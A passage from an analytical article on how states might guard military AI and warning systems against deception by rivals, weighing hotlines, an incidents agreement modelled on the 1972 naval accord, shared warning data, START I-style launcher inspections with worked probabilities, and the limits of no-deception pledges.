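Such a channel is most useful when the rival isn't the deceiver, and it helps only if someone answers. Carla Freeman, a China specialist quoted by AsiaOne, says Chinese officials won't talk until their top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". That is too slow for a missile warning but might be quick enough for a suspicious cargo ship. A government whose AI has been fooled may also keep quiet, because reporting the incident would reveal which trick worked.

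Horowitz suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 agreement that helped American and Soviet warships avoid dangerous encounters. It would give militaries a regular forum for sharing information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) expresses cautious hope for such agreements. Much military AI comes from private companies, so its standards and testing practices are already partly public and easier to write into an agreement than those of a secret programme. That could help states agree on how to test a warning system, but it wouldn't show whether someone was deceiving the system.

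Sharing data addresses the problem more directly. At the end of 1999, American and Russian officers monitored missile-warning data together in Colorado in case the millennium computer bug caused a false alarm. The two governments agreed in 2000 to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but never did. A rival could also falsify the data it shares, so each side would still need its own sensors to check some of it.

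The START I treaty of 1991 offers a better model. It let one side ask the other to display up to a tenth of its mobile launchers in the open for satellites per request, which limited how much of the force became visible at once. Suppose a state has secretly moved 30 of its 100 launchers and put dummies in their places. If the other side can choose any ten to inspect and always recognises a dummy, it has a 98% chance of finding at least one. If it recognises only one dummy in five, the chance drops to about 46%. Better sensors and software would therefore make such an agreement more valuable.

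A general promise not to deceive would be much harder to check. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival is cheating, and that it would detect cheating 20% of the time. If it finds nothing, its estimate that the rival is cheating should fall only from 50% to 44%, because successful deception leaves nothing to find. An apparent violation may also be an accidental fault in the data or the work of a third country. And no state will list its decoys for inspectors while its missiles depend on them to survive.

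New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, contained no such promise. It banned concealment that would impede verification but allowed normal cover at missile bases. It expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it.
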